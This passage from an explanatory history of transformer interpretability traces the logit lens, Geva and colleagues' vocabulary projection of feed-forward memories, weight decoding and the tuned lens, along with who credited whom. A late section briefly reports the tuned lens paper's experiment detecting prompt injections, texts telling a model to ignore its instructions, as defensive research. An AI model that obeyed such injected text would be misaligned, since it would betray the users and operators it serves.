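Random picking is a weak baseline, though. "The" makes up around one word in twenty of ordinary English, so a memory that always predicted "the" might also reach 3.5%. The individual cases are more convincing. The group took the 100 value vectors with the highest top probabilities, 97 of which came from layers 11 to 16, and checked each one against its key's 50 best-matching texts. For 46 of the vectors, the top token matched the next word in at least one text. One vector in layer 15 decoded to "part", which was the right next word in 92% of its key's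 texts. Another, in layer 16, decoded to "line" and was right in 84%. A general preference for common words would not produce matches like these.

The group had assumed that all layers use the same space as the output matrix, an assumption they called naive. They suggested that it might fail in the lower layers, which would explain why value vectors there decoded to tokens unrelated to their keys. They found it notable that some middle layers did share the output's space, but left the reason to future work. nostalgebraist had already asked why layers would share that space, and answered by pointing to residual connections and weight decay.

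### The logit lens in section 5.2

The group next examined how memories combine, since a single memory does not make a prediction. They ran the model on 4,000 sentence beginnings from text outside its training data. Between 10% and 50% of a layer's memories were active at a time, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's combined output favoured a token that none of its memories ranked first. Suppose one active memory scores "tea" 5, "coffee" 4 and "milk" 0, while another scores them 0, 4 and 5. The totals are 5, 8 and 5, so the layer favours "coffee", although neither memory ranked it first.

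Section 5.2 of the paper turns to how layers combine. The group wrote *r* for the residual vector that arrives at a layer's feed-forward sub-block, and computed

softmax(*r* *E*)

at every layer. They measured how often the top token matched the model's final output, and how much probability each layer gave to that output. This is the logit lens calculation, except that the formula has no LayerNorm.

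Even that difference may come from the model. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) noted that the WikiText model, unlike GPT-2, does not normalise after its feed-forward updates. If nothing comes between that model's last layer and its output matrix, softmax(*r* *E*) applies the model's own final step to an earlier vector, as nostalgebraist did with GPT-2. A smaller difference is that *r* comes from between a layer's attention and feed-forward sub-blocks, whereas nostalgebraist read the output of whole layers.

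Geva and colleagues reported that the bottom few layers had already determined roughly a third of the model's predictions, and that the share grew rapidly from layer 10. "Determined" is a strong word for what they measured, because a layer's top token could match the final output, lose its place in the next layer and regain it later.

In a stricter count for the 2022 paper, Geva's group took 10,000 examples and recorded the layer at which the model's final prediction became the top-ranked token and stayed there. In the WikiText model, this happened by layer 5 in about 30% of cases, which is close to the original estimate. In a 24-layer GPT-2, it happened by layer 12 in only about 12% of cases, and in 34% it didn't happen until the last layer.

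These figures qualify nostalgebraist's claim that GPT-2's distributions often come close to the final one long before the last layer. The count suggests that GPT-2's final top token usually reaches first place late. Both could be true, since a token can rank second or third for many layers. The models also differed in size, and Geva's group left GPT-2's normalisation out of their formulas, which could change some of the figures.

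Geva's group also decoded the feed-forward output by itself and compared it with the residual. In most cases the residual's top token stayed the same after the sub-block, usually even though the sub-block's own top token was different. When the residual's top token did change, it rarely changed to the sub-block's. More often a third token replaced it, as "coffee" did above. The group suggested that feed-forward sub-blocks may work partly by suppressing the current top token. They checked 100 such changes in the last layer by hand. In 66 the new word had little to do with the old one ("people" became "same"), and in 34 they were related ("later" became "earlier").

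On this point the academic paper was probably first. Geva and colleagues posted it in December 2020, and nostalgebraist's notebook on the separate contributions of attention and feed-forward sub-blocks dates from May 2021. Geva's group revised the paper in September 2021 and presented it that November at EMNLP, a major conference on language processing. Section 5.2 very probably goes back to the first version, because it appears in a copy of the paper whose newest references date from 2020. The earlier date also strengthens the case for independence, because the group would have had four months to come across nostalgebraist's post, instead of a year if they had added the section in the revision.

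### Splitting an update into concepts

In the 2022 paper, Geva's new group started from the idea of decoding at every layer. A feed-forward sub-block adds a sum of value vectors, so one can decode the whole sum and also calculate what each memory contributes to each token's score. The group called these contributions sub-updates.

Softmax exponentiates scores, so adding to a token's score multiplies its weight. In the toy case, the score changes of 3, −1 and 1 multiply the weights of "cat", "dog" and "sat" by about 20, 0.37 and 2.7. Multiplying the middle layer's probabilities by these factors and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives the final probabilities.

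To test whether people could interpret sub-updates, the group sampled ten value vectors per layer from the WikiText model (WikiLM) and from the 12-layer GPT-2. Graduate students examined the 30 top tokens for each vector and marked groups of at least four that shared a recognisable concept, such as food and drink or pronouns. This time the group included random vectors with the same average and spread as the real ones.

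| Model | Top tokens tied to a concept, real value vectors | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|
| WikiLM | 55.1% | 22.7% |
| GPT-2 (12 layers) | 36.7% | 16% |

The random vectors' scores show how readily people find patterns in a list of words. But the kinds of patterns people found in them make the result stronger than it first appears. In WikiLM, all the patterns in random vectors were names, which make up much of that model's vocabulary. In GPT-2, the students tied only 4% of the random vectors' tokens to a concept based on meaning, compared with 24.9% for the real vectors. The concepts also appeared in every layer, including the lower ones where the first paper had found no link between keys and values. Geva and colleagues concluded that value vectors represent general concepts more than particular next words.

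The group's argument for splitting up the updates is less secure. The students also marked whole feed-forward outputs, which the group reported were harder to interpret, with 19.7% of tokens tied to a concept in WikiLM and 11.8% in GPT-2. But those figures exclude stop words and punctuation, and the figures for sub-updates appear not to. With them included, whole outputs scored 39.4% in WikiLM and 46% in GPT-2, where sub-updates scored 36.7%. Lists of commas and "the"s are uninteresting, but the comparison should treat them the same way for whole outputs and sub-updates.

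Normalisation matters more here than it did for WikiLM, because GPT-2 has a LayerNorm before its output matrix and the group's main formulas omit it. They tested the effect by decoding GPT-2's value vectors with and without the LayerNorm and comparing the top 30 tokens. Tokens on both lists made up 64.5% of the tokens on either, which means the lists shared about 23 or 24 tokens. A change of that size would usually leave the concepts recognisable but would alter the exact ranking.

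### From reading to intervention

nostalgebraist had not tested whether changing a vector changes the output in the way its decoded tokens suggest. Geva's group tested this on toxic language. They searched the decoded value vectors of GPT-2 for words such as "safe" and "thank", picked ten vectors by hand in under five minutes, and fixed their coefficients at 3 so that they were always strongly active.

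They then gave the model 1,225 prompts that tend to produce very toxic text. The share of toxic completions fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, a reduction of 47%. Self-debiasing, a competing method, reduced it by 37%, and a list of banned words reduced it by 20%. Their method also made GPT-2 somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text.

The choice of vectors mattered a lot. When the group used an automatic toxicity scorer to grade the decoded tokens and picked ten vectors at random from those with low scores, toxicity fell by only 10%. So decoding to harmless words is not enough to make a vector useful. The hand-picked vectors promoted words connected with safety, thanks and good conduct, and turning them up greatly reduced toxicity. This result is better evidence for the decoding than the students' judgements are.

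The second application was early exit. The group guessed that certain sub-updates become active once the model's prediction stops changing, so they recorded which kinds were active at that point in a set of examples and stopped the computation when a similar mix appeared. In WikiLM this skipped 20% of the layers on average, and the early answer matched the full model's in 94.1% of cases. The sub-updates therefore carry a usable signal, but they had no clear advantage over classifiers the group trained on the hidden state, which reached up to 94.4% accuracy and skipped about 19% of the layers.

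Researchers still use the key-value reading. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) treats it as established background. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Ye, Suzuki and colleagues compared it with the method that had largely displaced it, which trains a separate network, the sparse autoencoder, to break activations into interpretable features. The original memories scored in a similar range on all eight measures of a standard benchmark. In Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, simple classifiers that detect properties such as sentiment scored 0.876 using the memories and 0.879 using the autoencoder.

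A randomly initialised model scored 0.837 on the same test, so the measure does not separate good features from poor ones very well. The benchmark also scores a memory mainly by when it becomes active and what happens when someone changes it. That supports treating memories as units, but it is little evidence that softmax(*v* *E*) gives their correct meaning. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, still lists the main limitation of vocabulary projection as the assumption that the middle of the model shares a space with the output, an assumption Geva's group had called naive.

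### Why the post is missing from the references

nostalgebraist's post is not in the reference list of the September 2021 version of the first paper, nor in that of the October 2022 version of the second. In the later paper, Geva and colleagues explained that one can read a distribution over the vocabulary from the representation at any layer, and credited this to the first paper. The credit is accurate in that section 5.2 does it. But a reader with no other source would conclude that the technique began there.

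A missing citation does not show whether the authors knew about the post. They might have worked out the operation themselves and either never seen the post or learned of it before publication. They might also have read the post and left it out because they did not cite forum posts. The reference list would be the same in each case, so evidence of independence has to come from the rest of the papers.

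There is a good case that Geva's group reached the idea independently in the first paper. They used a different model and different measures from nostalgebraist's, and they took their framework from research on neural memory. They had already multiplied value vectors by the output matrix, and doing the same to the residual vector is a very small step. They also presented the shared space between layers as an open question, without citing or testing nostalgebraist's explanation, as they could have done if they had read it.

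This evidence is inconclusive. The work with the students must have taken a long time and may well have begun before the post appeared on 31 August, but the analysis in section 5.2 needed only a few lines of code and could have been added last. The references include papers from conferences held in November and December 2020, so the group was still working on the text after the post was public. Both works describe layers as refining a prediction, but that idea was already common in research on residual networks, so the overlap isn't proof that one borrowed from the other.

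A convention against citing blogs is a poor explanation for why the first paper did not cite the LessWrong post, because it also did not cite academic predecessors such as Kao's paper on BERT, Jastrzębski's on residual networks and Elbayad's on early exit. A simpler explanation is that the group did not think decoding a hidden state was a technique that needed a source. They introduced the top token of a decoded vector as "a generic shorthand" and did not present it as an invention, while their claims of novelty were about the memories.

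This explanation no longer fits by 2022, when the group gave a source for the operation and added Elbayad's paper to their references. They also cited web material, including *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a long 2021 article by Nelson Elhage and colleagues that appeared only on a website, and an item labelled as an OpenAI blog. They could still have hesitated to cite a pseudonymous forum post, whereas Elhage's article listed its authors by name. Or they may not have known of the post, though that is harder to believe two years after it appeared than four months after.

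Later authors have related the post to Geva's papers in different ways. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), a study of how models answer multiple-choice questions, cites them together as proposing the same technique. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of interpretability research, states that researchers quickly adopted the logit lens, then places Geva's papers among the early works that followed it. Geva's papers did come later, but nothing in the reference lists indicates that Geva's group had adopted anything from nostalgebraist.

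*Backward Lens* (2024), which Geva co-wrote, is the nearest thing to a statement from the 2021 paper's authors. It credits nostalgebraist with having "discovered" that hidden states can be turned into vocabulary probabilities, and in the same passage cites the 2021 paper for its work on the feed-forward weights. The passage does not mention what Geva's group had read in 2020.

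## When did the forum and academic lines begin to cite each other?

An academic paper cited nostalgebraist's post within a year, in August 2021. Geva's group cited it in 2022, in a paper about a tool that shows what each layer of a model predicts. That November, two researchers posting on LessWrong built on the logit lens and on academic work that decodes a model's weights. At first, these authors did not agree on what the post had contributed. One paper credited the post with a view of the residual stream that predates it, and credited Geva with the decoding of hidden states.

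### The first two citations

*Ecco* (Alammar, 2021) is probably the first research paper to cite the post, though a less visible one could have come earlier. It presents a free Python library for looking inside transformers, and it appeared in the demonstrations volume of the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a leading conference on language processing.

One of the library's functions plots how a token's rank changes from layer to layer. Alammar credited nostalgebraist with "compelling visual treatments" of this kind and explained that they came from passing hidden states through the output head, which a model normally applies only to its last layer. The passage describes the logit lens accurately but does not name it.

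Alammar also used the method to compare two candidate words. After "The keys to the cabinet", the correct verb is "are", but the nearby singular "cabinet" might mislead a model into choosing "is". In DistilGPT-2, a smaller version of GPT-2, only the last of the six layers ranked "are" above "is". Although this is only one sentence, it has a correct answer, so it tests whether each layer is right, whereas nostalgebraist's plots mostly tested whether each layer agreed with the final output.

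*Ecco*, an academic paper from August 2021, cites the forum post on the logit lens. Its main text does not mention Geva's December 2020 paper on feed-forward sub-blocks, though much of *Ecco* deals with the same subject.

The second citation came on 22 December 2021, when *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gave the post its own related-work subsection, "The Logit Lens". It credited "the LessWrong user Nostalgebraist" and wrote the calculation as *W_U* *x*, the unembedding matrix times a hidden state, with no normalisation.

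Elhage's group, at the AI company Anthropic, said that nostalgebraist had explored the same linear structure that their own work relied on. But they argued that because the residual stream is a sum, it makes more sense to study the parts that add up to it. They did this in very small models with at most two layers and no feed-forward sub-blocks. For each attention head (one of several units that work side by side in an attention sub-block), they multiplied the head's weights by the embedding matrix on one side and the unembedding matrix on the other. This produced a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, in which each entry shows how much attending to one token raises the score of another as the next word.

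The logit lens requires running a text through the model, while this table depends only on the weights. Elhage's group therefore connected nostalgebraist's method to reading weights, which Geva's group had arrived at through a different approach.

These two citations are not independent signs that the field had noticed the post. Chris Olah, who drafted Elhage's article, is among the people Alammar thanked for feedback on *Ecco*. Elhage's group thanked Evan Hubinger, who writes on LessWrong as evhub and had suggested an experiment in the comments under nostalgebraist's post. These acknowledgments show that the early citing authors had contacts with each other and with the forum, but not how anyone first heard of the logit lens.

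### Geva's group cites the post

In April 2022, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues first described *LM-Debugger*, an interactive tool based on their work on value vectors. For any input, it shows each layer's top tokens before and after the feed-forward update, along with the ten value vectors that contributed most. Users can strengthen individual vectors or turn them off and see how the output changes.

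The group's main example is the phrase "This book is for", which could continue with a purpose or a person. In a 24-layer GPT-2, the top tokens at layer 4 after the update were "example", "the", "instance" and "all". At layer 15 they were "sale", "anyone", "the" and "ages", and by layer 20 they were "anyone", "beginners", "adults" and "readers". The top tokens therefore shifted gradually from purposes to people. In another example, GPT-2 continued "My wife is working as a" with "nurse", "teacher" or "waitress". When the group amplified two value vectors whose top tokens related to software, the top continuations became "software", "programmer", "consultant" and "developer".

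This tool's method for decoding hidden states is the logit lens. The paper's formula omits the normalisation, but a later paper by two of the same authors reports that the tool's code applied it to hidden states.

In *LM-Debugger*, Geva's group credited the method to their own 2022 paper on concepts in value vectors. Under related work, they wrote that Alammar and nostalgebraist "interpret the token representation in terms of the output vocabulary", as their tool does. They said they went a step further by also decoding the feed-forward updates. This did go further than the original post, but nostalgebraist's notebook of May 2021 had already examined the output of feed-forward sub-blocks. The more distinctive step in *LM-Debugger* is to split each update into the contributions of individual value vectors.

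The citation also helps explain why the post is missing from the group's paper on concepts. Geva, Avi Caciularu and Yoav Goldberg co-wrote both papers and revised both in October 2022, but only the revised paper on the tool cites nostalgebraist. By then, the omission can't have been due to ignorance of the post or a rule against citing forums.

The purposes of the two papers may explain the difference. The group had to compare the tool with similar ones in the paper about it, and nostalgebraist's plots were an obvious example. They needed a source for an operation in the paper on concepts, and Geva's earlier paper provided one.

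### Reading every weight matrix as tokens

Guy Dar, who also co-wrote the paper on the tool, then led a broader study with Geva and others, *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar et al., September 2022). It proposed that researchers could decode all of a transformer's main weight matrices into tokens. Geva's earlier work had decoded only value vectors, and Elhage's had been limited to very small models.

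The formula for an attention head shows how this works. Let *E* be GPT-2's shared embedding matrix, with one column per token. Let *W_VO* be the weights that turn the vector a head reads at one position into the vector it writes at another. The decoded head is

*E*ᵀ *W_VO* *E*

This gives the same kind of token-by-token table that Elhage and colleagues had used. In the three-word example, suppose a head turns any vector (*a*, *b*) into (*b*, 3*a*). It turns the vector for "cat", (2, 0), into (0, 6), which scores 0 for "cat", 12 for "dog" and 6 for "sat". It turns the vector for "dog", (0, 2), into (2, 0), which scores 4 for "cat", 0 for "dog" and 2 for "sat". The largest entry in the table is from "cat" to "dog", so the head's main effect is to promote "dog" when the input is "cat".

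The formula is an approximation. Dar's group started with a matrix *E*′ that exactly undoes *E*, so that a hidden state *x* is equal to (*xE*)*E*′. Putting this into the head's calculation gives

*x* *W_VO* *E* = (*xE*)(*E*′ *W_VO* *E*)

The right-hand side describes the same head as an operation on token scores. In practice, the group replaced *E*′ with *E*ᵀ because people can read only the top of a list of 50,000 tokens, and with an exact inverse the top few tokens represented the vector poorly.

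For GPT-2, each table has about 2.5 billion entries, and the medium-sized model the group studied has 384 heads. They chose a few heads by hand and listed the 50 strongest pairs for each. Some heads paired words by gender or geography, while others joined parts of words. For the feed-forward sub-blocks, they compared the top 100 tokens of each key with those of its value vector. The overlap was at least 15% in about 5% of pairs, and they showed random examples from that group. The examples show that some weights are readable, but they can't be used to estimate how many.

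A comparison of two BERT models with the same vocabulary, trained from different random starting points, provides better evidence. Dar's group decoded both sets of weights and matched the layers whose decoded weights were most strongly correlated. Layers tended to match the layer with the same number in the other model, but without the decoding, the matches looked random. This fits nostalgebraist's thought experiment about rotation, since two models can store the same information along different directions, and the vocabulary gives them a common set of labels.

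The group also tried to connect two models without any training. They took hidden states from a 24-layer GPT-2, converted them into token scores, and converted the scores into hidden states for a 12-layer GPT-2. The last three layers of the smaller model, which the group had fine-tuned to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, then processed these. In three of 11 attempts, the combined model was right about 70% of the time. In the other eight, it did not do significantly better than guessing, which would be right 50% of the time. The vocabulary evidently carries some information from one model to the other, but not reliably.

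A third test raised a problem for the theory. The group fine-tuned GPT-2 on film reviews and decoded the changes in its weights. Changes to the weights that read from the residual stream often decoded to words such as "masterpiece" and "incompetence", but changes to the value vectors and attention output weights did not, even though these write to the residual stream and so should be the easiest to read as tokens. Dar and colleagues called the result curious but did not explain it.

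They also gave credit in an unusual way. They credited Elhage's group with popularising the idea of a residual stream that layers read from and write to, and said in a footnote that nostalgebraist had originated it. They then called decoding the hidden state at every layer "an exciting consequence" of this view, and cited Geva's work for it.

This credits nostalgebraist for the wrong part. Jastrzębski's group described residual networks as refining an answer step by step in 2017, and Elhage's group traced the design to even earlier networks. The "consequence" is the main subject of nostalgebraist's post, but Dar and colleagues cite the paper on the tool for it. That paper mentions the post, so a reader who follows the reference will find nostalgebraist there. The footnote is in the December 2023 revision of Dar and colleagues' paper and may not have been in the 2022 version.

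### A LessWrong post on the same matrices

In November 2022, two months after Dar's paper first appeared, Beren Millidge and Sid Black of Conjecture, an AI safety company, published a LessWrong post about decoding weights. They credited nostalgebraist as the first to write about the logit lens, and credited a recent paper with decoding weights. They linked to that paper without naming its authors, but their description fits Dar's paper.

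After trying that paper's code, they concluded that its best results were unrepresentative and that most individual neurons (Geva's memories) promoted a mixture of unrelated tokens. They suggested decoding directions that combine many neurons instead.

To find those directions, they used singular value decomposition, or SVD, a standard way of splitting a matrix into simpler parts:

*M* = *s*₁ *u*₁ *v*₁ᵀ + *s*₂ *u*₂ *v*₂ᵀ + …

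Here *M* is the weight matrix, and each term reads the incoming vector along one direction, *u*, and writes along another, *v*. Each term's strength is *s*, and the strongest term comes first. Millidge and Black took the directions with the same number of dimensions as the residual stream, multiplied them by the unembedding matrix, and looked at the top tokens.

In the toy case, the head that turns (*a*, *b*) into (*b*, 3*a*) has two terms. The stronger one reads the first number and writes three times that number to the second position. It writes along (0, 1), which scores 2 for "dog", 1 for "sat" and 0 for "cat". The weaker one writes along (1, 0), which decodes to "cat". The stronger term therefore identifies the same effect as the largest entry in Dar's table.

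Millidge and Black found that in the later layers, 70% to 80% of the 50 strongest directions were interpretable. In one head of the medium-sized GPT-2, separate directions decoded to writing, recordings, newspapers and social media. The percentage depends on what people count as interpretable, and Geva's tests with random vectors had shown that people find some patterns by chance. One commenter pointed out that SVD also finds recognisable topics in a simple table of word counts, so readable directions may be weak evidence of what the model is doing.

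Another commenter noted that SVD doesn't give a unique answer when two strengths are equal. If the toy head turned (*a*, *b*) into (*b*, *a*), both strengths would be 1, and any two perpendicular directions would be valid. One choice includes (1, 0), which favours "cat", and another includes the diagonal, which gives all three tokens the same score. Millidge and Black replied that the strengths in the attention head they had plotted were far enough apart to avoid this problem.

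The two works had different strengths. Dar's group compared different models and covered more kinds of weights, including those that determine which tokens a head attends to. Millidge and Black said their method had never worked on those weights. But they had a way to rank directions by their effect, and they tested some by deleting them from the model, which changed the scores of words related to the deleted direction more than those of unrelated words. They also tried using GPT-3 to label directions automatically.

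SVD has a mathematical advantage for attention heads. Dar's group had also split each head into 64 parts, using the rows and columns of the trained weight matrices directly. But mixing the columns of one matrix and undoing the mixing in the next does not change what the head does, so a single column may not mean anything. SVD gives the same directions with or without the mixing, as long as no two strengths are equal. This argument does not apply to feed-forward sub-blocks, because the function between their two matrices acts on each neuron separately.

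Dar's paper does not cite Millidge and Black in its main text, even in the revision of December 2023. In February 2023, Olah added their post to a list of follow-up research on the page of Elhage's article. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) cites the post as "Beren & Black, 2022", with Millidge's first name in place of the surname.

### Credit by component

By 2023, papers that used both lines of work usually distinguished between them. In *VISIT* (2023), Shahar Katz and Yonatan Belinkov presented a tool that draws a model's calculation as a graph of decoded vectors. They described the logit lens as nostalgebraist's observation and treated the decoding of fixed weights as a separate line of research.

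Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, used only the logit lens to study what happens inside a model when the examples in its prompt have wrong labels. If a prompt labels positive film reviews as negative, for instance, a model tends to copy the mistake. They applied the lens at every layer of 11 models and measured how often the correct label scored highest.

With correct examples, accuracy tended to rise from layer to layer. With wrong examples, it was similar in the early layers but then fell. GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, averaged 37% accuracy over 14 tasks when the labels were wrong. Leaving out every layer after the sixteenth, which is the same as applying the lens there, raised this to 48%. Doing the same with correct labels lowered accuracy only from 66% to 64%. The later layers therefore did most of the copying. Removing five attention heads that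 appeared to be responsible shrank the accuracy gap between correct and wrong examples by an average of 39%.

Halawi's group gave the full formula for the method, including the final LayerNorm. They called it the "logit lens", cited only nostalgebraist for it, and discussed it alongside papers on early exit.

Katz and Belinkov later worked with Geva and Lior Wolf on *Backward Lens*, the 2024 paper that describes the decoding of hidden states as nostalgebraist's discovery. They extended the decoding to gradients, which training uses to update the weights. The gradient for a weight matrix is a sum over token positions. Each term multiplies the matrix's input vector by a second vector, which measures how the loss changes with the matrix's output. For each matrix in a feed-forward sub-block, one of these two vectors has the same size as a hidden state, so the unembedding matrix can decode it.

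In the toy case, when "cat" is the right answer at the middle layer, the loss falls fastest in the direction (1.32, −1.32). Decoding that direction gives 2.64 for "cat", −2.64 for "dog" and 0 for "sat". The decoded gradient shows that training would push the model towards "cat" and away from "dog".

Between 2020 and 2023, authors increasingly chose whom to credit based on what was being decoded. They cited nostalgebraist for decoding hidden states, which they called the logit lens, and Geva's group for decoding weights, which they usually called projection to the vocabulary or embedding space. The name "logit lens" took time to spread. Alammar described the calculation without using the name, and Dar's group presented it as a projection, but Halawi's group later used "logit lens" as the name of an established method.

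This division overlooks the hidden states that Geva's group decoded in 2020. Kao's group missed out on the most credit. Alammar, Elhage, Geva, Dar and Halawi all presented the decoding of hidden states without crediting the group's BERT paper for it.

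## How did the tuned lens change the method, and whom did it credit?

The tuned lens adds a small trained correction to the logit lens at each layer. This lets researchers decode models such as GPT-Neo, whose middle layers store information in a different form from the last layer. Nora Belrose and seven colleagues, most of them at EleutherAI, presented it in March 2023 in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. They credited nostalgebraist with the original technique and listed Geva's group among those who had used it. They did not cite Kao's paper on BERT.

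The correction also changed what a reading means. Belrose's group trained it to match the model's final output, so a tuned lens can show the answer at a layer where the model is still computing an earlier step. Researchers at Anthropic made this criticism in 2026, when they proposed the Jacobian lens.

### What the logit lens leaves out

The model's last hidden state is the sum of a middle layer's state, *h*, and the updates that all the later layers add to it. If *u* stands for the sum of those updates, the model's final scores are

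LayerNorm(*h* + *u*) *W_U*

Belrose's group pointed out that the logit lens amounts to setting *u* to zero. In the three-word example, the later layers add *u* = (1.5, −0.5) to the middle state (0.5, 1), and the model's answer is "cat". Setting *u* to zero changes the answer to "dog".

The logit lens in effect sets the later layers' contribution to zero, which is a somewhat arbitrary choice. If those layers add much the same vector whatever the text is, the final normalisation and unembedding matrix were trained only on states that include this vector. A state without it may decode to nonsense, even if the middle layer holds a sensible prediction.

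nostalgebraist had reported in 2021 that the lens fails on GPT-Neo. Belrose's group confirmed this with GPT-Neo-2.7B, where the lens gave nothing interpretable before layer 21 on their sample text. They found similar trouble in BLOOM, an open multilingual model, and OPT-125M, a small model from Meta. In more than half the layers of these two models, the top guess was often the token the model had just read.

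That is the reverse of the puzzle in nostalgebraist's post, where the input seemed to vanish after GPT-2's first layer. It also resembles what Kao's group counted as a success in BERT. In a model that predicts the next word, though, a reading that repeats the input could mean either that the layer has no prediction yet or that it has one the lens can't decode.

The group's other complaint was that the readings are biased. To measure this, they averaged the probability that the lens gives each token over a whole dataset, did the same for the model's final output, and took the KL divergence between the two averages. An unbiased lens could be wrong about individual passages, but it would give a token such as "the" the same average probability as the final output does.

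The logit lens had a bias of around 4 to 5 bits at most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. The probabilities it gave tokens were therefore too low by a factor of about 16 to 32, in a geometric average weighted by how often the model predicts each token. By the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia-160M and Pythia-12B, two EleutherAI models of very different sizes, differ by only 0.0068 bits.

Bias matters to anyone who, like nostalgebraist, reads the layers as a developing prediction. If the lens always underrates "the" at layer 10, a rise in "the" by layer 20 doesn't show that the model has found evidence for it in the text. Belrose's group compared this to a gambler who loses money because others can always predict which way the gambler's beliefs will shift.

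The group claimed that this bias exists even where the lens is useful. But their figure comes from a model on which the lens was already known to work badly, and they measured it with the model's last layer kept in place, as in nostalgebraist's 2021 extension. The figure is weaker evidence about GPT-2, where the plain lens works reasonably well.

### From a constant to a translator

Belrose's group corrected the lens in two steps. They first replaced the missing updates with a learned constant vector, *b*, instead of zero:

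LogitLens(*h* + *b*)

Suppose training produces the constant (1, 0) for the middle layer in the toy case. Adding it changes the state from (0.5, 1) to (1.5, 1), which gives scores of 3 for "cat", 2 for "dog" and 2.5 for "sat". "Cat" now comes first with a probability of 0.51, and the divergence from the final output falls from 0.93 to 0.19. The constant is the same for every text, so it can't supply everything the later layers would have added.

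A constant doesn't help if layers store the same information along different directions. The group found signs of this in Pythia-12B by comparing how the numbers in the hidden state vary together at each layer. Layer 4 introduced two dimensions with such large variance that they dominated the comparison. When the group removed those two, the pattern changed gradually with depth, and layers further apart were less similar.

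The second step was therefore a learned matrix, *A*, which converts one layer's directions into those that the unembedding matrix expects:

TunedLens(*h*) = LogitLens(*A* *h* + *b*)

Each layer has its own translator, made up of *A* and *b*. The translator can undo the rotation in nostalgebraist's thought experiment. In the toy case, a matrix that turns (*x*, *y*) into (−*y*, *x*) changes the rotated state (1, −0.5) back into (0.5, 1), and the reading changes from "cat" back to "dog".

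But the group trained the translator to minimise the KL divergence between its output and the model's final output, which in this example favours "cat". Nothing in the training marks "dog" as the right reading. If the middle state contains enough information to work out that the answer will be "cat", training encourages the translator to output "cat" straight away, which is a different aim from undoing a rotation.

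The group trained the translators to match the model's own output rather than the word that came next in the text, to discourage them from learning things the model had not. They started every translator as the identity, which leaves the state unchanged, so training began with the ordinary logit lens. Training ran for 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, or about 66 million tokens. Training a full set of translators took under an hour on a machine with eight graphics processors.

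The tuned lens keeps the model's own unembedding matrix, so it has far fewer weights to train than an ordinary probe for each layer would. For the largest GPT-2, *A* has 1,600 × 1,600 entries, or about 2.6 million. Over 48 layers, that is 123 million weights, against 3.9 billion for probes. The group also reported that training new unembedding matrices took more steps and larger batches, and often gave worse predictions.

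### How much better are the predictions?

Belrose's group compared the lenses by perplexity, which measures how well predictions fit the text. If a lens always gives the correct next token a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. The group evaluated each model on 16.4 million tokens.

The tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every depth in the Pythia models and in GPT-NeoX-20B, the largest model in the study. The group plotted the gains as curves but gave no summary number. Results also varied less between models that EleutherAI had trained separately, which matters because researchers want differences in readings to come from the models and not from the lens.

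For GPT-Neo, the group again kept the model's last layer in place, as in nostalgebraist's earlier partial fix. Their success with that family therefore used the translator together with that fix. They tested the two separately on BLOOM-560M, where the translator lowered perplexity with and without the last layer.

Translators trained on one model could also work on another. The group trained translators on LLaMA-13B and applied them to Vicuna-13B, a chat model that other developers had fine-tuned from LLaMA. On a set of conversations, they did about as well as translators trained on Vicuna itself. Fine-tuning had apparently left the form of the hidden states mostly unchanged.

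The applications gave more mixed results. One was detecting prompt injections, which are texts that tell a model to ignore its instructions. The group ran Pythia-12B on nine multiple-choice tasks, used the tuned lens to record how the probability of each answer changed across the layers, and applied standard algorithms to flag unusual patterns. The detector was perfect or nearly so on five tasks. On one of these, a set of yes-or-no questions called BoolQ, it ranked an attack as more unusual than a normal prompt almost every time. With the logit lens, this happened 61% or 89% of the time, depending on the algorithm.

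The tuned lens beat the logit lens at this job, but a simpler detector that used no lens did at least as well on eight of the nine tasks. It measured how far a single middle layer's state was from normal.

The group also extended Halawi's experiment on misleading examples to BLOOM and GPT-Neo, where the logit lens had been too unreliable to use. As in the original experiment, middle layers gave more accurate answers than the last layer. Halawi and Jacob Steinhardt worked on both papers, so this was not a fully independent check.

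In an appendix, the group used the translators to decode weights into tokens, which Geva's group and Millidge and Black had done without translators. They scored each list of decoded tokens by how similar the tokens were in meaning, and compared the scores for Pythia-125M's real weights with those for shuffled weights. Most of the directions found by singular value decomposition were no more readable than chance, but a minority clearly were. This is a useful check on Millidge and Black's high percentages, though it covers a different model.

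The group wrote that the tuned lens consistently widened the gap between real and shuffled weights, but in three of their own eight comparisons the gap narrowed slightly. For value vectors, it fell from 0.0108 to 0.0098. Translators are trained on whole hidden states, so they may not suit the separate pieces.

### Does the model use what the lens reads?

A lens could predict the output from information that the model doesn't use. To check for this, Belrose's group searched the hidden state for the direction whose removal changes the tuned lens's output the most, then for the next most important direction at right angles to it, and so on. They removed each direction by setting the state's value along it to the average over a dataset.

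They then removed the same directions from the model's hidden states, ran the remaining layers, and measured the change in the final output. At layer 18 of Pythia-410M, ranking the directions by their importance to the lens and by their importance to the model gave a correlation of 0.89, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They found no direction that mattered a lot to the lens but little to the model.

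The group also tested whether the lens and the model respond in the same way to changes in the hidden state. If a change doubles the probability of "dog" in the lens, it should have a similar effect on the model's output. At each layer of Pythia-160M, the group replaced the values along the ten most important directions with values from another text. The lens and the model shifted in more similar directions at later layers, and agreement was somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens throughout.

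These tests make it unlikely that the tuned lens relies on accidental patterns, at least in small models, but they can't show that the words it displays describe what a layer is doing. Suppose a model identifies Mars as the subject of a question before answering "red". A lens could use the direction for "Mars" to predict "red" and display only "red". Removing that direction would change both the lens's output and the model's, so the lens would still pass both tests.

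### Whom Belrose's group credited

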